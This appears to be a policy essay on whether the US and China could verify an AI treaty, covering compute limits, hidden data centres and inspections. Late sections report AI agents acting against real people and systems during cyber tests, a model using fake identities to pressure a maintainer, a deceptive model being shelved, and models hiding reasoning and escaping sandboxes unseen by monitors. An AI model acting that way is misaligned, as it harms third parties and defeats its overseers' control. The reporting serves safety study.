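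The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that the popular story of a race is misleading because Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. The main document supporting this view is the government's AI Plus plan of August 2025, which does not mention AGI and, according to the German broadcaster DW, aims to put AI into industry, services, health care and government. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites several analysts who think the two countries differ on where AI's value lies, with American companies pursuing AGI and China looking for near-term uses. An essay in the journal American Affairs cautions against assuming that China is settling for second best, since its leaders may sincerely have judged that most of the benefits will come from wide use.

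Those who think China is racing point to its AI laboratories. *Deep mutual distrust* says these are just as focused on superintelligence as their American rivals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers mostly compete in other ways, but it names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, as exceptions. These are large exceptions because the two companies matter so much to Chinese AI.

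ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a skeptic. The believer's best argument is that DeepSeek's success changed the mood in Beijing and led to high-level meetings and new promises of investment. The skeptic replies that Xi has not ordered a national effort to pool resources for AGI, and that Chinese laboratories have far less money than American ones.

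Some of this disagreement arises because analysts are looking at different people. High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) observes that Chinese technology leaders talk openly about AGI, while policymakers do not seem focused on a race to it. A treaty would depend more on the policymakers, if they were willing to restrain the companies.

China's shortage of chips makes its intentions harder to judge. By one estimate, it has about a seventh of America's computing power. A government that wanted to race but lacked the hardware would also promote AI in factories and hospitals, so the AI Plus plan does little to show whether China lacks the ambition to race or the means.

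China's choices when it can get chips would be more informative. The United States now licenses sales of the H200, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia, and Bessent says Chinese orders have been few. He attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry. A government racing to build superintelligence would presumably let its companies buy every H200 they could, whereas one with a longer timeline might prefer to save those customers for its own chipmakers. The small number of orders could therefore be a sign that Beijing is not racing.

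The sign is weak, though, because Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad, at least until the November curbs. A country can also be heading for superintelligence by the slower route.

Much of the skeptics' evidence is also out of date, coming from 2025 or early 2026. In September 2026 a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, said recently that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement. Officials who saw AI only as a tool for factories would have little reason to say these things. The statements show that officials are thinking about very powerful systems, but not that they have decided to race to build them.

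China's leaders could still decide to race to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a view that shapes debate in San Francisco and Washington, that if automating AI research is the decisive step, whoever takes it first wins. If Chinese leaders came to share that view, they would have a strong reason to change course. For now, it seems most likely that the leadership cares most about wide use of AI while some of China's best laboratories are racing.

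### Where the evidence runs out

It is fairly clear that the US and Chinese governments both want to lead in AI. Washington says so and funds the effort, and in 2017 Beijing set a goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Both acknowledge some shared dangers, including AI that escapes human control. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that both have an interest in avoiding catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together.

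It is much less clear whether either country would keep a verified limit. No such limit on frontier AI has ever existed, so neither has a record of keeping or breaking one. Their refusals to slow down are weaker evidence than they seem, because each side was objecting to a slowdown that it thought would favor the other. Trump's stated reason was that China might catch up, which a limit on both countries would partly address. Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal a ploy to delay China, and Amodei did also want to block sales of chip-making equipment to China. The public record doesn't rule out an estimate of 20% or of 80% for the chance that either country would keep an even-handed limit.

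There is even less evidence about what either country would do with a decisive lead in AI, because nobody has had one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* casts doubt on whether anyone could keep one. It puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two or three months, down from 12–14 months, and notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If that is right, the most frightening question about intentions may never come up, but governments that think a decisive lead is possible will still worry about it.

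### The case that intentions are the main unknown

The American and Chinese governments deeply distrust each other, and each can give reasons. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing the most advanced American models on an "industrial" scale (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). On September 8, 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. China called the charge "groundless" (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026), and its commerce ministry defended distillation as standard practice in the industry.

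Two days later Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had captured users' exchanges with its Claude model to use as training data. It also said that users from China's armed forces and defense companies had entered weapons plans into Claude. American officials distrust even the informal meetings that academics and retired officials hold to build understanding, and allege that China sends spies to them.

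Distillation by itself does not prove hostile aims, since any company that is behind would be tempted by a cheap way to catch up. But the accusations make governments' promises harder to believe. If a government let its firms copy a rival's models while it talked about cooperation, the rival would have reason to doubt that it would keep a treaty.

The rewards for deception could also be very large. Suppose China is three months behind and both countries agree to a six-month pause. If China secretly kept working at its usual pace while the United States stopped, it would end up three months ahead. If the United States cheated instead, its lead would grow from three months to nine. Anyone who agrees with Bessent that nothing else would matter after losing this race has to take the temptation to cheat seriously and assume that the other side feels it too.

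Better AI science would not remove uncertainty about states' intentions. Both countries gain from learning how to control AI systems, and their researchers can publish what they find, but a government that plans to cheat will try to hide it. More powerful AI would also make hidden intentions matter more, because a state with bad aims could do more harm with it. On this view, even if technical progress led the two governments to agree about the dangers of AI, they might still be unable to trust each other with it.

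### Intentions that governments have not settled

The argument from distrust assumes that states have firm intentions that they could hide. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal likewise assume that states know their own preferences. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, gives reasons to doubt that states have such settled views on AI. Governments disagree about how important the technology will be, and each is likely to change its mind several times during a long negotiation, because its priorities shift every time it "wakes up" to what AI can do.

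Leicht's best example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer markets. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had negotiated the early compromises. They had little reason to trust deals made under different priorities, and the law nearly failed.

India is another case. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a framework that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the first unlimited access to advanced American chips. Leicht argues that a government aware of what AI might mean for its security would have fought hard over its place, and that India, which was in the second tier, did not. Perhaps India objected in private. But it may not have decided how much it wanted the chips, in which case other states could not have learned its intentions even with perfect spying.

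Britain had clearer aims, but they did not last. It hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and tried to make such meetings permanent. Leicht says that the effort faltered as more countries took an interest and stopped accepting Britain's focus on safety, until France dropped safety from the agenda. Britain changed government in 2024, and in February 2025 both Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

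American policy has also changed with elections. The Trump administration withdrew the three-tier framework in May 2025, four months after the previous administration issued it. Policy has also changed within a single presidency. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, but in November 2026 his administration was tightening chip controls again. Bessent had to play down differences between his views on chip restrictions and those of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

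China has had the same leader throughout, yet its position on chips and talks seems to be shifting as its models improve. Several agencies oversee AI there, and American officials have struggled to work out whom to negotiate with. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Communist Party might set up a leading group, the kind of body it uses to centralize decisions that involve several agencies. Until it does, the agencies may want different things.

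The assumption is more accurate for broad aims. Presidents Biden and Trump both restricted chip sales to China, and both wanted America to stay ahead. But they differed in how they pursued the lead and what they would trade for it, and those are the preferences a negotiator most needs to know.

Many of these shifts may also be changes in states' beliefs about AI rather than in their values. If so, some of what looks like uncertainty about their preferences is uncertainty about AI.

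That reply does not cover every intention, because some aims are much older than frontier AI and do not depend on what anyone discovers about it. One is China's claim to Taiwan, which Xi raised with Trump at the same meeting where he called for human control of AI. Other states already know that Beijing wants Taiwan. AI might change whether Beijing thinks it could take the island with acceptable losses, and that depends partly on what the technology turns out to do.

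## Whether states could see an agreement being broken

Negotiators who cannot tell what a rival state wants may still be able to see whether it keeps its promises. How well they can see this depends on what it promised. Three likely promises are to limit the computing power used to train a model, to test models for dangers before release, and to report accidents.

Breaking a compute limit leaves physical traces, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity. Outsiders may notice the building before the training starts.

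Skipped tests are harder to spot. Other states can see that a company has released a model, but not whether it ran the tests its government promised. They can test a public model themselves and may find a danger that the promised tests should have caught, but by then people are already using it. If a laboratory keeps a model for its own use, outsiders may never hear of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an invited inspector would have to confirm which model, data and code the developer used. Otherwise, the tests might cover the wrong model.

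If a government doesn't report an accident, other states may not be able to tell that it happened. They would find out only if the accident did harm abroad or an insider talked. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that states share incidents and safety evaluations to make themselves more predictable to one another. Because such sharing is often voluntary, it can start quickly, but a state can also leave out whatever embarrasses it. The alert system that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 could have this weakness too.

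### Data centers, chips and power

Most proposals for AI treaties rely on controlling chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as tools or processes that make one party more confident that another is following the rules. Baker and colleagues divide verifying compute into two tasks, checking that declared data centers are doing what their owners say and checking that there are no undeclared ones.

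Inspectors could check declared data centers using security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, or power meters. They could also rerun part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the same result. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around these technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. Interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary spying are available sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

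Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about declared sites. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can insist that the owner switch them off, and can easily confirm that they are off. This remedy is blunt and works only on chips the inspectors know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first. They measure a site's size in H100s, an older Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. Satellites reliably detect data centers of about 10,000 H100s (around 10 megawatts) or more. One program for finding them in satellite images caught every site above that size in its sample and missed every site below it. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records don't reliably reveal small sites either, since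 many ordinary businesses use as much power as a small data center.

Whether a small hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table gives rough times for a hidden site to reach three such limits, assuming that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice.

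| Size of site (H100s) | Would satellites spot it? | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Almost certainly | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A state would need close to 100,000 chips to break the loosest limit within a year, and that many are hard to hide. It could break the strictest limit in a month with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss.

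The table assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records help to limit estimates of how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although its catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips may have no known owner, which would be enough for ten sites of 100,000. New chips are much easier to track, because one Dutch company makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the advanced processors.

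The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, and all these estimates rely on public evidence, so intelligence agencies may do better. But the agencies' record with other weapons is mixed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Iran began a secret nuclear program around the late 1990s, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons, but a secret AI project could finish long before anyone defected.

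### Why states turn inspectors away

Inspectors with free access could find much of what satellites miss. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states often refuse such access. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but they may also reveal military secrets.

In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and another watches it. In each period, the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Coe and Vaynman assume that success is obvious at once, so the chance that cheating comes to light is *p* = λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep the agreement if

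*pS* ≥ λ*G* − *k*,

where *S* is the most the agreement can offer it for complying, *G* is what it gains by arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying.

Suppose λ is 10%, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If *G* is 50, the watcher has to detect at least 33% of unfinished efforts, and if *G* is 80, at least 67%. But the inspected state can tolerate only so much monitoring, because a watcher that learns enough will prefer attacking it, or racing ahead of it, to keeping the agreement. If that limit is 50%, the two states can reach an agreement in the first case but not the second. This is discouraging for agreements on AI, because anyone who thinks that nothing else matters after losing the race puts *G* very high.

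The assumption that a state's success in arming is obvious also fits AI badly. Coe and Vaynman reason that a newly armed state would show off its weapons to gain bargaining power, but a state with a secret AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for spying or for building a better model.

Inspectors in a data center might learn how a company trains its models, or what the armed forces use them for. American agencies already accuse Chinese firms of copying American models, so they seem very unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

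Clever design has sometimes solved this problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites anytime and anywhere, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. An equivalent for AI would measure a training run without exposing the model. Baker and colleagues outline devices that might do this, but many do not exist yet.

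### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that how hard a technology is to control depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely armies and economies use it (integration). Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and their inspections reveal more secrets when the technology is widely used.

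Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies. A reactor program for electricity looks much like the early stages of a bomb program, but nuclear technology has few uses, so states could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their armed forces. Warships have many uses but look different from cargo ships, so naval powers in the 1920s and 1930s could check limits on them without inspections. Technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart fall into what they call a "dead zone." For example, the superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, but failed largely because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, and inspections would have exposed too much else. The only agreement in the dead zone was the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it.

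Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. This is a strong argument against treaties that ban only military AI, since the same model can plan both delivery routes and air strikes.

The argument is weaker against a compute limit, which would apply to every large training run, so inspectors would not need to tell military from civilian uses. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell army trucks from civilian ones. The drawback is the harm to civilians, which for AI might include slower progress in medicine. Vaynman and Volpe also left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so they did not directly test whether states can control chips. But a compute limit does not solve the problem of integration, because one data center may serve a hospital, a bank and an army.

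Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might instead make rules about behavior, such as how they use AI against one another, and watch for the effects. This approach needs far less inspection, but a state can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but not for a system that has escaped human control.

### What a refusal reveals

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal note that a state's willingness to accept inspections tells observers something about its goals even before the inspectors find anything. An offer to open data centers can be strong evidence that a government would keep a limit, but a refusal is weaker evidence that it would not, because many governments that would keep the limit also refuse. If half of the governments that would keep the limit refuse inspections, and nine-tenths of the others do, a refusal lowers an observer's estimate of the chance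 that a government would keep it only from 50% to 36%.

A state's refusal to admit inspectors can be badly misread, as Iraq's was. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996. It still kept inspectors away from some sites, including Saddam Hussein's palaces, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The officials were wrong about what Iraq was doing, though closer to the truth about its intentions, since it had planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended.

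Refusing inspections is less suspicious from a secretive government than from an open one, because inspectors would reveal more that outsiders do not already know. Open governments refuse too. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing proprietary information.

### A limit that everyone keeps

A compute limit might stop working even if every state kept to it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a new method cut the requirement to a tenth, a state could stay within a limit of 10²⁵ operations and build what used to take 10²⁶. Cameras in every data center would confirm that nobody had cheated, but states would still be uncertain about the state of the world, because neither the cameras nor a record of a rival's private deliberations would show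 how much compute is now safe.

It can turn back into uncertainty about behavior. Negotiators might respond by lowering the limit, but a lower limit is harder to police. At 10²⁷ operations, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to break the limit. At 10²⁶, it would need ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better chips, and methods for spreading a training run over many places, make hidden sites harder to find even if the limit stays the same. How quickly a compute limit becomes unverifiable therefore depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. (Conditions for relaxing a limit would have to take account of the same discoveries.)

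### How much trust verification could replace

Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring is good enough, states have "no need for trust." Whether a rival is a security seeker or an expansionist no longer matters, because other states would catch any cheating at once and respond. This is right for the narrow question of whether a rival will secretly break a limit, provided that states can respond in time. Suppose China is three months behind the United States and both pause. If China cheats and the United States finds out after a month and restarts at once, its lead shrinks to two months. If restarting takes two more months, the United States loses its lead entirely.

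Verification also creates a new need for trust, because the inspected state has to believe that the inspectors' government won't exploit what the inspectors learn. Saddam Hussein, with good reason, did not believe this. A neutral inspectorate would help only if both sides thought it was impartial and safe from spies.

A state can also leave openly. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Inspectors can report such a change of mind but cannot prevent it. Governments also have to want an agreement, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that in arms control this comes before any question of enforcement.

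On current evidence, states could probably verify compliance with a loose compute limit, at least by detecting large secret projects. They could not yet confidently verify compliance with a strict limit, or be sure that a rival had run its tests and reported its accidents. Under a loose limit, states could worry less about whether a rival would cheat, but they would still need to know what it might do with the AI the limit allows. An expansionist state could comply fully with the agreement and still use a permitted model to coerce its neighbors.

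Some dangers would remain even if every state complied and meant well. Shoker and colleagues observe that developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it further after training. A model might therefore stay under the compute limit, pass every required test and still be able to do something nobody thought to test for. Baker and colleagues say that checking whether a state has kept a technical rule is separate from judging whether the rule makes anyone safer.

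## How much anyone knows about how frontier AI will behave

Whether a technical rule makes anyone safer depends on how AI itself develops, which inspectors cannot learn by watching a rival. Negotiators would need to know how fast AI systems will improve, whether the systems will do what their developers intend, whether they will help attackers more than defenders, and how much a country gains by being ahead. Researchers have learned a good deal about the first three in 2026, but much less about the last.

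### How fast capabilities will grow

The best recent evidence on pace comes from METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research and development at one leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

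METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell clearly whether the model succeeded. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate rests partly on an index that combines results from many tests. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Across that range, the past year brought between 13 months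 and nearly three years of progress at the old pace.

Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is.

The cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size, because if AI is causing it, better AI may speed things up further. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more.

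Faster researchers do not produce better models at the same rate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, on average, while the models improved only about twice as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and it may not work. AI also cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Nevertheless, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

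Forecasters draw very different conclusions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, which he introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress once AI automates AI research. Paul Christiano, who studies alignment, gave another forecast on the same podcast, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

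| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | 2030 | Expects it |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | Within a year | About 33% |

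The forecasts differ more on dates than on probabilities. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed, however, that 20% and 50% are not hugely different and that the world needs a plan either way. This seems right, since a government willing to prepare for a 50% chance of such an upheaval should probably prepare for a 20% chance too.

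These four are not a representative sample of experts, and a wider group would probably disagree more. The futurist Ramez Naam, for example, is skeptical that AI systems that improve AI will lead to an intelligence explosion. He argued this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) in September, before METR published its findings.

### Whether AI systems will do what their developers intend

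The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot guarantee that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, will always behave as intended.

AISI learned this partly from its own mistake. In a test of hacking ability, it gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs, agents used this access to act against real people and systems, well beyond their task. AISI then suspended its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened its controls. Bot Mutiny reports, citing Anthropic, that Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during an AISI test to pressure a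 real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Anthropic reviewed four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behavior misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four. The configuration error explains part of what happened, but a careful employee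 who saw signs that the targets were real would have stopped to ask.

Developers can catch some problems before release. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. The tests found the problem, but OpenAI had trained the model without knowing how to prevent it.

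A developer that cannot guarantee good behavior can at least watch for bad behavior. Usually a second AI model reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and tries to stop it before it does harm. This is becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives results from three of their experiments:

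- Hidden reasoning. The researchers measured how hard a math problem each model could solve without writing out its work. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes.
- Control over written reasoning. When told to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones. They still found it hard to keep up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.
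- Escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The researchers told models to try to get out while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the 45% excludes those. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs there. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. Because the researchers told the models to hide content or break out, the experiments show what models can do but don't measure how often they would do it unasked.

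Experts had expected oversight to get harder. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. They drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, governments, charities and universities. Experts agree much less about where this leads. Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how AIs would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and about how much weight to give the fact that today's AIs mostly seem nice. More tests of today's models might narrow that disagreement but cannot end it.

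Protection against misuse of models has measurably improved. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks," general ways around a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get around the safeguards on every system they tested. Even a model that resists malicious users may do something that no user asked for.

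### Whether attack or defense gains more

On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier simulations and that nobody deliberately left a way in. In April, the best model had only just managed to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

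EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. But the gap between the older model and the two newer ones is far too large to be luck.

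The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The paper also says the task was easier because no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could do to a real company with the released version. It is better evidence of what the developer, or a government that had stolen the model, could do.

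Defenders can use the same models, but perhaps not as freely. Martin's September article sets out an argument by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, and AI tools do well with such clear feedback. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, and a mistake can take down the system they are protecting, so a person has to weigh each step. If Chismon is right, the attackers' advantage comes partly from how organizations work, and better AI will not automatically remove it. The NCSC is building automated defenses for government networks, but Chismon concedes that nobody yet knows how to make them safe enough to act alone.

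The strongest evidence for defense is how quickly companies are repairing software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of the widely used operating system Linux fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. AI is helping to find such flaws, and each repair protects everyone who installs it.

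Evidence on actual attacks has changed within weeks. In early November, experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the number of flaws AI was uncovering. On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and many used cheap open models. So far, AI seems to have mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. After the Zero Energy test, the agency went further and published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

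Attackers probably have the advantage for now, especially against organizations that are slow to install patches. Who will have it in a few years is less clear, because developers may use the same models to remove flaws before they release their software. All this evidence concerns computer networks, so it does not settle whether AI could find a rival's submarines or missile launchers, which matters more to the nuclear balance.

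### What a lead is worth

There is no direct evidence of what a country could do with a lead in frontier AI, so estimates depend on the other three questions. The Zero Energy test suggests that even a short lead could matter. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in and its successors always did, so a state one generation ahead might be able to do something that its rival cannot. The NCSC's report of attackers using cheap open models is evidence against this, since it suggests that useful abilities spread. A lead may still be decisive if the leader can do something irreversible before the others catch up.

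It is also unclear whether a lead would grow or shrink. Suppose a follower starts three months behind, measured in months of progress at the old pace. If the leader now moves at *s* times that pace and the follower at *f* times, the gap after a year is 3 + 12(*s* − *f*) months. The table uses METR's range for Anthropic as the leader's speed.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap after a year |
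|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 15 months |
| 3 | 1 | 27 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 months |
| 2 | 2.25 | None |

If the leader moves at twice the old pace, the gap might quintuple or disappear, depending on how fast the follower moves. Chinese laboratories can also use AI to speed up their research, and American officials accuse some of them of copying American models, but they have fewer chips for experiments. METR's estimate covers a single American company, so it does not measure how fast the Chinese laboratories are moving.

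Even a gap of 27 months might not bring lasting power. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and how far such gains carry over into the wider world is uncertain. An army also has to buy new systems, connect them to its weapons and train people to use them. No experiment or historical record so far supports Bessent's confidence that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, though he could be right.

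### What some developers know and others do not

Several AI companies have evidence about how frontier AI will behave that others lack, because they have tested unreleased models and know how those models were trained.

METR's assessment shows how much of this knowledge is private. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, determines how long a compute limit would stay useful. Anthropic therefore has evidence on this question that any state negotiating such a limit would want.

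The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report can leave different impressions. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

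METR looked at the private version again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

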